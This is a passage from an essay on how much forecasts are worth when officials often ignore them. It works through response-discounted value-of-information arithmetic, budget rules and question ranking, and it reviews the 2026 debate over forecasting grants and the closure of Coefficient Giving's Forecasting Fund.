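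Newer forecasts also reduce the value of old ones. Millner and Heyen (2017) give the example of Anna, whose organisation must have its resources in place before a hurricane arrives on Friday. She plans using Sunday's forecast, knowing that more accurate ones will follow and that changing her plans will be costly. Sunday's forecast is valuable because it lets her start early. A forecast that officials ignored has already lost that advantage. If the agency has a warning with a σ of one half and then gets a new forecast from the same team, it should follow the new one regardless of what the two forecasts are, so the old one is worth nothing.

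Officials also learn something from the event that reopens the question. If an attack on a neighbouring country raised the agency's estimate to 60%, even a fresh forecast would be worthless, but if a milder scare raised it to 20%, a fresh forecast would be worth 11.2. The *Eₜ* in the formula therefore has to use what officials would know at that date without the old forecast.

Research can also influence officials gradually. Carol Weiss argued in 1977 that officials use research more to understand a problem than to find a solution. Conaway, in *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake*, thinks this is probably far more common than the direct use that people usually look for. Weiss later suggested that decision-makers might take five to ten years or longer to respond to a consistent body of evidence. A probability with a half-life of one year would be nearly useless by then, but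 a way of thinking about the problem could last that long. A member of the *AI 2027* team has said that he now prefers work whose main value lies in new frameworks rather than specific numbers. To count a framework's benefit, an analyst would have to identify an option it led officials to consider or a later response it made more likely.

Claims about delayed use can be tested once they include numbers. The four-year example implies that officials eventually act on about half of the warnings they first ignored. Under its assumptions, the chance that an organisation would have gone back to none of ten ignored warnings from seven or more years ago is less than one in a thousand. One crisis could revive several warnings at once, so ten warnings may be weaker evidence than this figure suggests. Good evidence for delayed use would be a briefing paper written during the crisis that relied on the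 old forecast, along with officials' account of what they would have done without it. As with the famine warnings, the search has to start from a list of every warning, not from the famous cases.

### Other readers of the same forecast

A public forecast can inform many decisions, and its authors pay to produce it only once. If *j* stands for each reader and *C* for the cost, the net value is

$$\sum_j V_j - C$$

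where *Vⱼ* is the response-discounted value for that reader, or the value under their actual decision rule if they make mistakes. Each reader has a different threshold and a different *r*. In the table, the original team publishes its forecast of an attack that would hit every reader, and everyone's prior is 10%. The hospital groups can each pay 2 to prevent a loss of 10. For the firms, preventing a loss of 10 costs 6, so they should ignore the warning, but some will buy anyway.

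| Reader | Number | Value to each if they act on every warning | Chance of acting on a warning | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency | 1 | 4.6 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| Hospital groups | 25 | 0.46 | 0.3 | 3.45 |
| Firms with an expensive defence | 10 | −0.22 | 0.3 | −0.66 |
| All readers | 36 | | | 3.25 |

The total is just above the team's price of 3, and most of it comes from readers who each gain little. None of them would pay 3 alone, since the forecast is worth less than 0.5 to the agency and about 0.14 to each hospital group. This is the usual economic argument for funding a public good, which one person can use without leaving less for others.

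The sum is too high if two readers would prevent the same loss. If the agency's defence also protected the hospitals, the hospitals' own defences would prevent no further loss whenever the agency bought its defence. The sum should also include attackers who read the forecast, with a negative value.

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says the institute's work should be compared with that of policy think tanks and organisations such as Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems. The benefits of such work are spread among many users and are hard to trace to particular decisions. The chief executive argues that billions of dollars are going into AI policy, so it is reasonable to spend a very small fraction on getting clearer answers. A member of the Swift Centre, which does forecasting for organisations, makes a narrower case in a reply to *Forecasting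 is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a post by a former top-ranked forecaster. The member thinks forecasting has probably received too much money overall but would spend some hundreds of thousands to maintain platforms such as Metaculus as a public good.

The comparison is a good reason to add up benefits across readers, but it doesn't show that the total is large. The chief executive admits to being disappointed by most attempts to measure the impact of think tanks and public-goods research, so the value of the organisations in the comparison is itself uncertain. Forecasts also go out of date faster than statistics. A correct figure for child mortality in 1990 is still correct today, whereas a forecast of the best benchmark score in December 2025 could inform a decision only until the end of that month.

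The post describes such work as hard but possible to measure, and suggests estimating how much a changed decision was worth and how much more likely the forecast made that decision. This is the same calculation as for a single agency, repeated for each reader.

Benefits to unknown readers are the hardest to check, because a forecast may always have another reader nobody has identified. A funder could test the claim by sending a warning to a random half of the hospital groups some months before the rest. If 10% of groups buy the defence without the warning and *r* is 0.3, 37% should buy it with the warning. With 100 groups in each half, a difference that large would be hard to miss. For a forecast already published, interviewers could ask a random sample of the people who downloaded it what they had planned to do before reading it and what they did afterwards. If almost nobody in the sample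 had changed a plan, a funder could no longer assume that the missing benefit was among the others who downloaded it.

### Track records and shared expectations

Forecasts that have resolved can no longer inform the decisions they addressed, but they show which forecasters were right. In the earlier example of an agency that could not tell whether it had hired the original team or the weaker one, a track record that showed which team it had was worth 0.7. If the agency commissions similar forecasts every year, it gains that amount each time.

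One organiser of the AI Digest survey says it aims to show how fast AI is moving relative to people's expectations, and to find out who predicts best. The forecasts are explicitly not meant to be directly useful for important decisions. The 2025 survey had 421 respondents, most of them early in their careers and with some experience in AI. Half expected AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's analysis compares the respondents' median forecasts with what happened by the end of 2025.

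| Question | Figure given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
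| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most benchmarks but underestimated revenue by almost half. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Someone planning defences could use such results to correct later forecasts. If events that a group gives a 10% chance actually happen 25% of the time, the agency should buy its defence when that group says 10%, and it gains 5 on average. But a correction needs far more than one year's results, and the errors in the table go in both directions.

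The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second survey, and its authors say that comparing their own 2025 forecasts with events was useful. They also suggest that AI would "naively" seem roughly on track to reach human level in 2030, because that was the forecasters' median date and their benchmark forecasts were about right.

That inference is weak, because people who expected human-level AI after 2030 did just as well on the benchmark questions as people who expected it by 2030. The later group scored slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39). Evidence helps to choose between two views only if it was more likely under one of them. As Epoch AI points out, people can agree about future benchmark scores and still disagree about how much those scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI.

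The survey was also too small to support strong conclusions about individuals. Ten of its questions resolved, all about the same year. An agency that began with even odds on whether it had the original team or the weaker one would need about 15 to 20 independent resolved questions, on average, to reach odds of ten to one, even though those two teams differ a lot. The organiser thinks some people already read too much into the second and third places on the leaderboard.

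The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a longer record. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. On four AI questions, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, while experts in the relevant fields had given it 24.6%. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that year. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate.

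Two of the results are useful to anyone commissioning forecasts. The median of many people's forecasts was more accurate than one person's forecast by about one standard deviation, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. A funder who learned this might buy fewer individual forecasts and more data on trends, and that changed decision would be a benefit.

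The results are much less informative about catastrophes. The institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the short-run questions and how likely they thought various disasters were by 2100. An agency therefore could not use short-run scores to choose between a forecaster who puts extinction at 1% and one who puts it at 20%. More questions resolve in 2030, which may help.

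Track records can also lower *r*. The post's author expects the predictions in *AI 2027* to prove much too aggressive and to make people who work on AI safety look like the boy who cried wolf. The *AI 2027* team member shares the worry but says discussion so far has mostly treated the scenario as pointing in the right direction. If officials become more sceptical, every later warning will have less influence, including warnings from other forecasters.

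Another claimed benefit is that forecasting contests find talented people. One lawyer says that a strong record on Metaculus led to research work at Epoch AI, and several successful forecasters went on to start or join AI organisations. Sceptics reply that these people would have done well anyway. A funder could test this by comparing people who just made the cut-off for a prize or published leaderboard with people who just missed it, since the two groups should be almost equally able.

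Claims that forecasts help by building track records are easier to disprove than claims that they help unknown readers, because the decisions involved are few and visible. Before the results come out, a funder can write down which forecasters it would hire and how much weight it would give each, then check whether the results change those choices. If they never do, the record has had no value to that funder. The survey's organiser has seen other people refer to the analysis a few times but is unsure how much impact the survey has had, and calls the decision to run it again borderline. The 2026 version took little time, though. The organiser spent 18 hours setting it up and guesses that helpers spent another 20 to 60 in total.

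### Wanting to know for its own sake

People often want information that they can't use. Economists call the value of such information non-instrumental, because it doesn't depend on any decision. In Golman and Loewenstein's 2018 theory of "information gaps", people's well-being depends on their beliefs and how much attention they give them, as well as on material outcomes. Someone who notices a question they can't answer may be willing to pay for the answer out of curiosity alone. The same theory explains why people avoid useful, free information, such as a medical test result, when they expect it to be painful.

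A forecast about superhuman AI benefits a reader who enjoys it and harms one who loses sleep over it, even if neither acts on it. The calculation should include both effects in a separate term added to the response-discounted value.

The agency need not count this term in a budget for reducing threats, because that budget is meant to reduce the expected loss from attacks and accidents, and satisfying a reader's curiosity leaves that loss unchanged. If the agency paid 3 for a forecast with a response-discounted value of 1.15 because its staff found it fascinating, it would have 3 less for defences. A budget for education or basic science could reasonably count the same benefit. The post's author compares forecasting to board games, which the author enjoys without claiming that they improve the world, and says that forecasting is dangerous because it makes people feel productive. A forecast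 that people enjoy can still be useful, but their enjoyment doesn't count towards reducing threats.

Understanding AI may prepare people to make good decisions later, which many would call a better reason to value it than enjoyment. This benefit is instrumental, so it belongs in the sum over future decisions, with a date, a response probability and an allowance for staleness. Also listing it as a benefit of understanding would count it twice.

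Curiosity is the easiest of these benefits to prove. Researchers could offer people a forecast about something they cannot affect and see how much money or time they would give up for it. The Brazilian officials who gave up lottery tickets to see a trial's results may have been partly curious, but they could also have used the results in their work, so that experiment cannot separate the two motives. A cleaner test would offer the same forecast to people who still had a relevant decision to make and to people whose decision was final. The amount the second group gave up would measure the forecast's non-instrumental value.

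## What the discount implies for forecasting budgets

A funder should buy a forecast only if its response-discounted value is higher than its cost. When every warning has the same chance of a response and the agency's default is sound, that value is *r* × EVSI, so a forecast that costs *C* repays its cost if *r* is above

$$r^* = \frac{C}{\text{EVSI}}$$

The break-even response rate is the share of warnings the agency has to act on for a forecast to be worth its price. The original team's forecast has an EVSI of 4.6, so its break-even rate is 33% at a price of 1.5 and 65% at a price of 3. Above a price of 4.6, the forecast is not worth buying even if the agency acts on every warning.

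The break-even rate is convenient because *r* is hard to estimate. An analyst who thinks *r* is between 0.4 and 0.7 can recommend the forecast at 1.5 without choosing an exact value.

The formula needs adjusting when the simple discount is wrong. If the agency's default is a mistake, the funder should divide the cost by EVSI + *D* to find the required response rate. For the agency that faces a 30% threat and has put off buying the defence, a forecast priced at 3 requires a response rate of 17% instead of 38%. If the defence would be ready for only half of the attacks, the forecast is worth at most 0.6, so a price of 1.5 is too high however often the agency responds.

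The table uses the ranges of *r* estimated earlier to show how large an EVSI a forecast needs if it costs $1 million.

| Decision | Range for *r* | EVSI needed to repay $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| AI company delays a release by weeks after its own tests | 0.2–0.7 | $1.4–5 million |
| Expensive response with the money and trigger agreed beforehand | 0.1–0.6 | $1.7–10 million |
| Volunteer maintainers fix software flaws that others report | 0.05–0.35 | $2.9–20 million |
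| Anyone acts on an outside forecast alone | 0–0.2 | At least $5 million |
| Expensive response with no money or plan arranged | 0–0.15 | At least $6.7 million |

$5 million is not much for a serious threat. If each unit in the agency example were $10 million, the attack would cost $1 billion, the defence would cost $200 million and the forecast's EVSI would be $46 million. A $1 million forecast would then break even at a response rate of about 2%. Many arguments for funding forecasts of catastrophes rely on response rates this low, which are very hard to check.

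### How much to spend in total

Many funders choose how much to spend on forecasting instead of accepting or rejecting one project. They should keep spending until the last dollar brings in one dollar of benefit. If EVSI depends on the budget *B*, the best budget satisfies

$$r \times \frac{d\,\text{EVSI}}{dB} = 1$$

How far a low *r* should cut the budget depends on how fast the returns diminish. If EVSI is 100(1 − e^(−0.1*B*)), which rises quickly and then levels off toward 100, the best budget is 10 ln(10*r*). If EVSI is instead 10√*B*, which keeps rising with spending, the best budget is 25*r*².

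| *r* | Best budget, flattening curve | Net gain | Best budget, square-root curve | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 67 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 24 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 5.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With a perfect response, the two curves justify almost the same budget. At *r* = 0.25, the flattening curve justifies a budget nearly six times as large as the square-root curve does, because its first few units are worth buying even when officials ignore most of the results. But only the flattening curve's best budget reaches zero. Its first unit is worth about 10, so below a response rate of 10% even that unit is worth less than it costs.

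At *r* = 0.25, a funder who forgot the discount and spent 23 on the flattening curve would lose only 0.5 overall. A funder who made the same mistake on the square-root curve and spent 25 would lose 12.5.

If EVSI grows in proportion to *B* raised to a power *a* between 0 and 1, the best budget grows in proportion to *r* raised to the power 1/(1 − *a*). Halving *r* cuts the budget by 58% when *a* is 0.2 and by 97% when *a* is 0.8. Fields where extra money keeps producing useful results therefore need larger percentage cuts when people are less likely to respond.

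Both curves are smooth, but real forecasting budgets may rise in steps. Suppose the agency can hire several teams as good as the original, that each costs 0.5, and that their errors are independent. The agency combines their reports correctly and buys the defence whenever the probability of an attack passes 20%. The last four columns give the net gain at different response rates.

| Teams | EVSI | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.25 | *r* = 0.1 |
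|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.60 | 4.10 | 1.80 | 0.65 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 4.94 | 3.94 | 1.47 | 0.24 | −0.51 |
| 3 | 6.66 | 5.16 | 1.83 | 0.17 | −0.83 |
| 4 | 6.84 | 4.84 | 1.42 | −0.29 | −1.32 |

The second team adds only 0.34. When only one of the two teams warns, the probability of an attack is 16.5%, so the agency buys only if both warn, and it misses more real attacks than it would with one team. A third team breaks such ties and adds 1.72. A funder who added teams one at a time until the next was not worth its price would stop at one, although three are better at full response. Judging a budget by its last dollar works only if each extra dollar buys less than the one before. Otherwise the funder has to compare whole budgets.

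Start-up costs create the same difficulty. If a project on the flattening curve has to spend 5 before it produces anything, the best budget at *r* = 0.25 rises from 9 to 14, but the net gain is only 0.8. Once *r* falls below about 24%, the best budget is zero. A funder with a low response rate should therefore fund a few projects properly or none, rather than give many projects a little each.

### When a weak response calls for a larger study

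Statisticians who design clinical trials have studied a similar problem. They usually choose the number of patients using conventional error rates and the smallest difference that doctors would care about, both somewhat arbitrary. Others have proposed choosing the size with the highest expected net gain, but they assumed that every future patient would get whichever treatment the evidence favoured. In *Optimal clinical trial design using value of information methods with imperfect implementation* (2010), Willan and Eckermann dropped that assumption and applied their method to two recent trials. They report that this had a profound effect on both the best sample size and the expected net gain.

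When officials often fail to act on forecasts, the best study can be smaller or larger, depending on whether stronger evidence makes them more likely to act. In the table above, cutting *r* from 1 to 0.25 reduces the best number of teams from three to one, because *r* is the same however strong the evidence. Suppose instead that officials follow the rule that favoured the cautious team earlier, under which the chance that they act rises in a straight line from zero at a 20% probability of an attack to certainty at 100%. One team's forecasts are then worth 1.6, and the net gain is 1.1. Five teams' forecasts are worth 6.9, and the net gain is 4.4, the highest for any number of teams.

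Which of these cases applies is an empirical question. The US cities mostly ignored the strength of the evidence when a message was new, so a funder should buy less forecasting for new messages. They paid close attention to it when they were already sending a message.

Willan and Eckermann also proposed a model for valuing strategies that improve implementation. After Andronis and Barton published their own adjustment, Willan and Eckermann replied in a letter, *Expected value of sample information with imperfect implementation* (Eckermann and Willan, 2016), whose subtitle calls for "appropriate counterfactual consideration". For a forecasting budget, the relevant alternative is often to spend the money directly on getting a response.

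### Paying for accuracy or for a response

The value of a forecast is *r* × EVSI, so a 10% rise in either has the same effect. But better forecasting can raise the value by at most 74%, because the original team's EVSI is 4.6 and perfect information is worth 8. If the agency acts on a tenth of warnings (*r* = 0.1), a better response could raise the value tenfold. In that case, perfect forecasting would add 0.34, and getting the agency to act on a fifth of warnings would add 0.46.

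Once the agency acts on more than about 57% of warnings, accuracy has more room to improve than the response does. The best use of the money also depends on what each improvement costs, since a funder might find that better data is cheap and a ministry's procedures are nearly impossible to change.

Spending on the response also makes it worth spending more on forecasts. On the flattening curve, a funder with *r* = 0.25 spends 9 on forecasts and gains 5.8. If paying 5 to arrange a contingency fund and a named official raises *r* to 0.5, the best forecasting budget rises to 16, and the net gain after subtracting the 5 is 19.

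People who work on forecasting have reached a similar view. The Forecasting newsletter's *Feedback loops for forecasting funding, builders' programs, corporate forecasting* (2025) describes a "Cassandra problem", in which accurate predictions do not matter unless they reach someone who uses them. Its author now values distribution and decision support as well as the forecasts. In an essay collected in Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, the director of the Swift Centre argues that forecasts help most when two people in the same room discover that their estimates are 40% apart.

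His point fits the calculations if the disagreement leads the two people to find out who is wrong. If they share an action threshold and both estimates are on the same side of it, their disagreement doesn't affect the decision at hand.

### Which questions to fund

A funder with a fixed budget should rank possible questions by *r* × EVSI per unit of cost. If costs are equal, a question with an EVSI of 6 and a 60% chance that officials act on the answer (0.6 × 6 = 3.6) ranks above one with an EVSI of 40 and a 5% chance (0.05 × 40 = 2.0). The table adds two more questions. All the figures are invented.

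| Question | EVSI | *r* | Cost | *r* × EVSI | Per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will attackers use AI against hospitals this year? | 9 | 0.3 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Can a company's next model escape its test environment? | 6 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Will AI become dangerous enough to justify a long halt in development? | 40 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| In what year will AI surpass people at every task? | 60 | 0.02 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

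A funder with 4.5 to spend who ranked the questions by EVSI would choose the last two and get back 3.2, a loss of 1.3. With the right ranking, the funder would spend 4.0 on the first three and get back 8.3. The remaining 0.5 should stay unspent or go to something else, since the last question returns less than it costs.

When *r* is small, a small error in it can change the ranking. The question about a halt would rank above the one about the test environment if *r* were 10% instead of 5%, and no evidence can distinguish those two figures. The funder should use the probability-weighted average of the plausible values for *r*, which may be well above the most likely value. If there is an 80% chance that officials act on 2% of warnings and a 20% chance that a crisis makes them act on 30%, the average is 7.6%.

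Adding up the values of several questions also assumes that each concerns a different decision. If two questions concern the same purchase, the second may add very little, as with a second team forecasting the same attack.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning, required questions that matter to many people and are "action-guiding". Its example of a question that fails was a candidate's chance of winning an election, since a move from 45% to 60% has no clear policy implications for most people. It favored conditional forecasts, such as the emissions to expect if a government adopts a particular carbon tax, and detailed ones, such as hurricane risk in particular regions.

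Whether a forecasting question can guide action depends on the reader, though. A change in the forecast from 45% to 60% may well change which election campaign a donor supports. One of the essays Manifund chose estimates the cost of swinging Senate races in 2024, at about $50 million for one of them. A forecast that is useless to a newspaper's readers can be valuable to a party treasurer, so the funder needs to know who will get it.

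Coefficient Giving also looked for applicants who had worked with high-stakes decision-makers or could show that such people wanted the tool. Both are reasonable signs of a higher *r*, but applicants did not need either.

### When to find out the response rate first

A funder can sometimes learn *r* before paying for a forecast, for instance by asking what an agency did about earlier warnings. Like the forecast itself, the answer has value only if it could change the funder's decision.

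Suppose the original team's forecast costs 1.5 and the funder thinks *r* is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.1, the two ends of the range for responses agreed beforehand. The average is 0.35, so the forecast is worth 1.61 and the funder buys it for a net gain of 0.11. A funder who knew *r* would buy only if it was 0.6, gaining 1.26 half the time, or 0.63 on average. Learning *r* before buying is therefore worth 0.52, about a third of the forecast's price.

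An enquiry into *r* has value only when the plausible values fall on both sides of the break-even rate of 33%. If the funder thought *r* was either 0.4 or 0.6, finding out would be worth nothing, because the funder should buy the forecast either way. The same is true if the two values were 0.05 and 0.2, because the funder should refuse either way. An enquiry is worth more when the forecast comes out every year, since it can inform many purchases.

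Buying the forecast and watching what happens is a slow way to estimate *r*. The original team issues a warning 17% of the time, so with one forecast a year there is a 39% chance of no warning in the first five years. If the agency ignores the first warning, the chance that *r* is 0.6 falls from 50% to 31%, the average *r* falls to 0.25, and the funder should stop buying. Stopping would be a mistake 31% of the time. With a list of past warnings, the funder could estimate *r* sooner and from more than one case.

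An enquiry should look at the specific kind of decision, because adoption rates in the US city trials differed widely between existing messages and new ones, which the average did not show.

### The Forecasting Fund and its closure

In 2026, people began arguing publicly about how much to spend on forecasting. The former top-ranked forecaster who called for an end to forecasting grants estimated that the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and time, had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without clear results. The post names many of the recipients but does not break down the total.

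The largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), reports a lower figure. In 2025, its *Forecasting* page listed 31 grants worth more than $44 million. It had made such grants since 2015 and had treated forecasting as a separate cause since 2024. The post's figure also covers other donors and investments in companies, so the two totals do not contradict each other, but nobody has published accounts that would confirm the higher one.

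Some individual grants are on record. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Forecasting"*, a list from the foundation that provides much of Coefficient Giving's money, includes these:

| Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| ARLIS, a university laboratory that works on intelligence and security, for forecasting platforms | September 2021 | $7,993,780 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, for the science of forecasting | December 2022 | $6,305,675 |
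| Metaculus, for platform development | April 2024 | $2,750,000 |
| Sage, for forecasting software | May 2024 | $550,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, general support | February 2025 | $10,080,000 |

The post says that the Forecasting Research Institute received tens of millions of dollars. The institute's grants on the list, including a small one from 2023, add up to $16.4 million. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* describes the February 2025 award as two grants covering three years. They fund research on forecasting methods and existential risk, the search for early warning signals, and work to make forecasts more relevant to high-stakes policy decisions.

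These are small sums for Coefficient Giving, which directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025 (Berger 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). A commenter on the post put the Forecasting Fund's grants that year at $15.9 million, which would be less than 2% of the total.

Coefficient Giving announced on 25 February 2026 that it was winding down the fund. It had planned to give $8–10 million through a request for proposals that had just closed, but it now expected to support fewer projects. The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving says it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. It gave no reason for the closure in either notice, so the closure doesn't show that its staff had found forecasting useless.

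Other groups were also affected. Sempere (2026), in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, reported losing a grant related to his newsletter. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, the founder of a small group that builds tools for estimating uncertain quantities announced that it would stop new work. His main reason was to take a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind, but he also said that fundraising was hard and that Coefficient Giving's forecasting fund had closed fairly quickly. Some money remains available. EA Funds is launching a Transformative AI Fund that lists forecasting among the fields it will support, and the post's author expects Coefficient Giving to spend at least $5 million a year on forecasting in 2026 and 2027.

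### The case for stopping

The post's author mainly complains that forecasters began with a tool and then looked for problems to solve with it. The author adds that most of the money went to platforms and software, and argues that funders would have paid teams to forecast important questions if forecasting were very useful. Other charitable work has visible results, such as the roughly 200,000 lives that the author credits to a charity distributing malaria nets, but the author knows of no forecast that led to a demonstrably better decision about anything comparable.

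One weakness of this argument is that it concerns past spending as a whole, while a funder has to decide about the next grant. Past failure is still evidence about *r*. Suppose each of Open Philanthropy's 31 grants had a 10% chance of changing an important decision in a way that outsiders could see. The chance that none did so would be about 4%. If the chance per grant were only 2%, the chance that none did so would be 53%. A complete lack of visible results would therefore be strong evidence against a 10% chance per grant, but almost none against a 2% chance.

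The record also has an apparent exception, since the Forecasting Research Institute seems to have had some influence on a call for better AI benchmarks. Some effects are confidential, and some grants paid for things like a university course, which nobody expected to change a decision.

The average grant is $1.4 million. To repay that, a grant with a 10% chance of changing a decision needs the change to be worth $14 million, and one with a 2% chance needs it to be worth $71 million. Governments make decisions that large about AI, but a typical question on a forecasting platform has no bearing on them.

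The post also argues that "hits-based" giving, in which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a rare great success, requires the funder to stop when the success does not come. The rule for the next grant leads to the same conclusion. Suppose there is a 10% chance that forecasting can produce one great success, worth $500 million, and that each $10 million grant has a 30% chance of finding it if it exists. The first grant has an expected value of $15 million. After one failure the next is worth $10.8 million, and after two it is worth $7.7 million, less than it costs, so the funder should stop. If the initial chance was 20%, the funder should stop after four failures. Making the first grants and ending them later can both be right, and people who agree on the record can disagree about whether to stop because they started with different estimates of the chance of success.

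The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive shares many of the concerns but is more positive about the benefits so far and those to come. For example, governments will probably spend many billions of dollars responding to AI's effects on the economy, and economists and AI researchers disagree about how large those effects will be. The chief executive thinks it is valuable to record each group's predictions so that officials can later see whom to trust. Forecasts that cost $10 million would pay for themselves if they improved $10 billion of spending by 0.1%. If officials acted on the forecasts only 5% of the time, the improvement would have to be 2% when they did.

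That does not sound like much, and this is a good case for a forecast because the decision and the people making it are easy to identify. But officials have to make much of this policy before the forecasts resolve. A track record that arrives after they have spent the money can help only with later decisions.

### Comparing forecasts with other uses of the money

Breaking even is too low a standard for a charity. A foundation that could gain $2 of benefit from every dollar it gives to other work should demand the same from forecasts. With *k* for the benefit per dollar available elsewhere, the best budget satisfies

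$$r \times \frac{d\,\text{EVSI}}{dB} = k$$

and the break-even response rate becomes *kC*/EVSI. A *k* of 2 has exactly the same effect as halving *r*. On the flattening curve, a funder with *r* = 0.5 should cut the budget from 16 to 9, and on the square-root curve from 6.3 to 1.6. The response rate needed for a forecast priced at 1.5 rises from 33% to 65%.

The discount matters for forecasting budgets because most of the evidence for the benefits of forecasting comes from AI. One reader of the chief executive's reply noticed that little of the reply would remain without its AI examples, and concluded that forecasting should compete for funding with other AI safety work, where the standard is higher. The chief executive broadly agreed, and argued that measuring AI should be funded alongside technical research and governance. An experienced forecaster had earlier guessed that most of Open Philanthropy's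 forecasting grants were worth much less than its AI safety grants.

Moving the remaining grants into a fund for AI makes this comparison more likely. Another commenter welcomed the closure for this reason, expecting forecasting to face the same criteria as everything else in the new fund.

People in the dispute also mean different things by forecasting. The experienced forecaster was talking about platforms where many people each spend a little time on a question, and would still consider paying people with both AI expertise and a strong record to study particular threats. A critic replied that forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive had probably redirected more charitable money than any other research in recent years. Both could be right. The rule applies to each kind of question separately, and a low average return for the field is a reason to drop the lowest-ranked questions first.

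Commercial prediction markets may not fund the forecasting that charities do not, though supporters sometimes hope they will. The companies that run them handle huge sums, but Sempere observes that prediction markets struggle to connect with real decisions and can turn into casinos. Hirshleifer's horse race supports this doubt, because gamblers will pay for information that helps them win money from one another even if it is useless to everyone else.

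### Small chances of very large effects

The dispute was partly about whether a funder can rely on a small chance of a very large benefit. A researcher connected with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of study results, replied that some organisations interested in forecasts together spend over $100 billion a year. The researcher thought the vast majority would do nothing substantive with the forecasts, but proposed collecting the confidential cases and making rough estimates. The post's author was sceptical of any argument that multiplies a small chance by a big number, because people are bad at estimating small percentages.

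The researcher answered that the percentage was a share of spending, and that one could track it. An organisation could list the programmes that use forecasts, add up their budgets and ask how much the forecasts changed. Suppose forecasts inform 1% of the $100 billion and improve the results of that spending by 1%. The benefit is $10 million a year. If both figures are 0.1%, it is $100,000. The first estimate would justify a substantial programme and the second would barely pay for one member of staff, so the argument cannot show how much to spend on forecasting until somebody measures both figures. But they can be measured, at least roughly, which makes this a better argument than one about a single decision that a forecast has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing.

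A 0.1% chance of gaining $1 billion has the same expected value as a certain $1 million, so a risk-neutral funder has no reason to reject small chances as such. But small chances are hard to value accurately. An error of four percentage points in *r* changes the value of a forecast by 7% when *r* is 60%, and by 80% when *r* is 5%.

Choosing the most promising proposals makes the errors worse. Suppose officials would act on 10% of warnings from one proposal in ten and on 1% from the rest, and that a reviewer classifies 80% of proposals of each kind correctly. Among the proposals rated at 10%, only 31% deserve that rating, and officials would act on an average of 3.8% of warnings. A funder who trusted the ratings would expect more than two and a half times the real benefit. Funders can correct for this by adjusting each rating towards the average for similar proposals before ranking them.

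A low break-even rate is also hard to test. If the break-even rate is 33%, it would be reasonable to give up on funding forecasting after eight ignored warnings in a row, because an agency that acted on a third of warnings would ignore eight in a row only 4% of the time. If the rate is 1%, it would take about 300. A programme that needs a response to only one warning in a hundred can therefore fail for decades before anyone can show that it has failed.

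A funder who wants to be able to stop funding a project should favour projects with higher break-even rates, or at least agree beforehand on how many ignored warnings will end the grant. Only warnings that call for a change should count. The original team would have to make about 47 forecasts to issue eight such warnings, so the funder would need to count responses across many agencies to know within a few years whether to stop.
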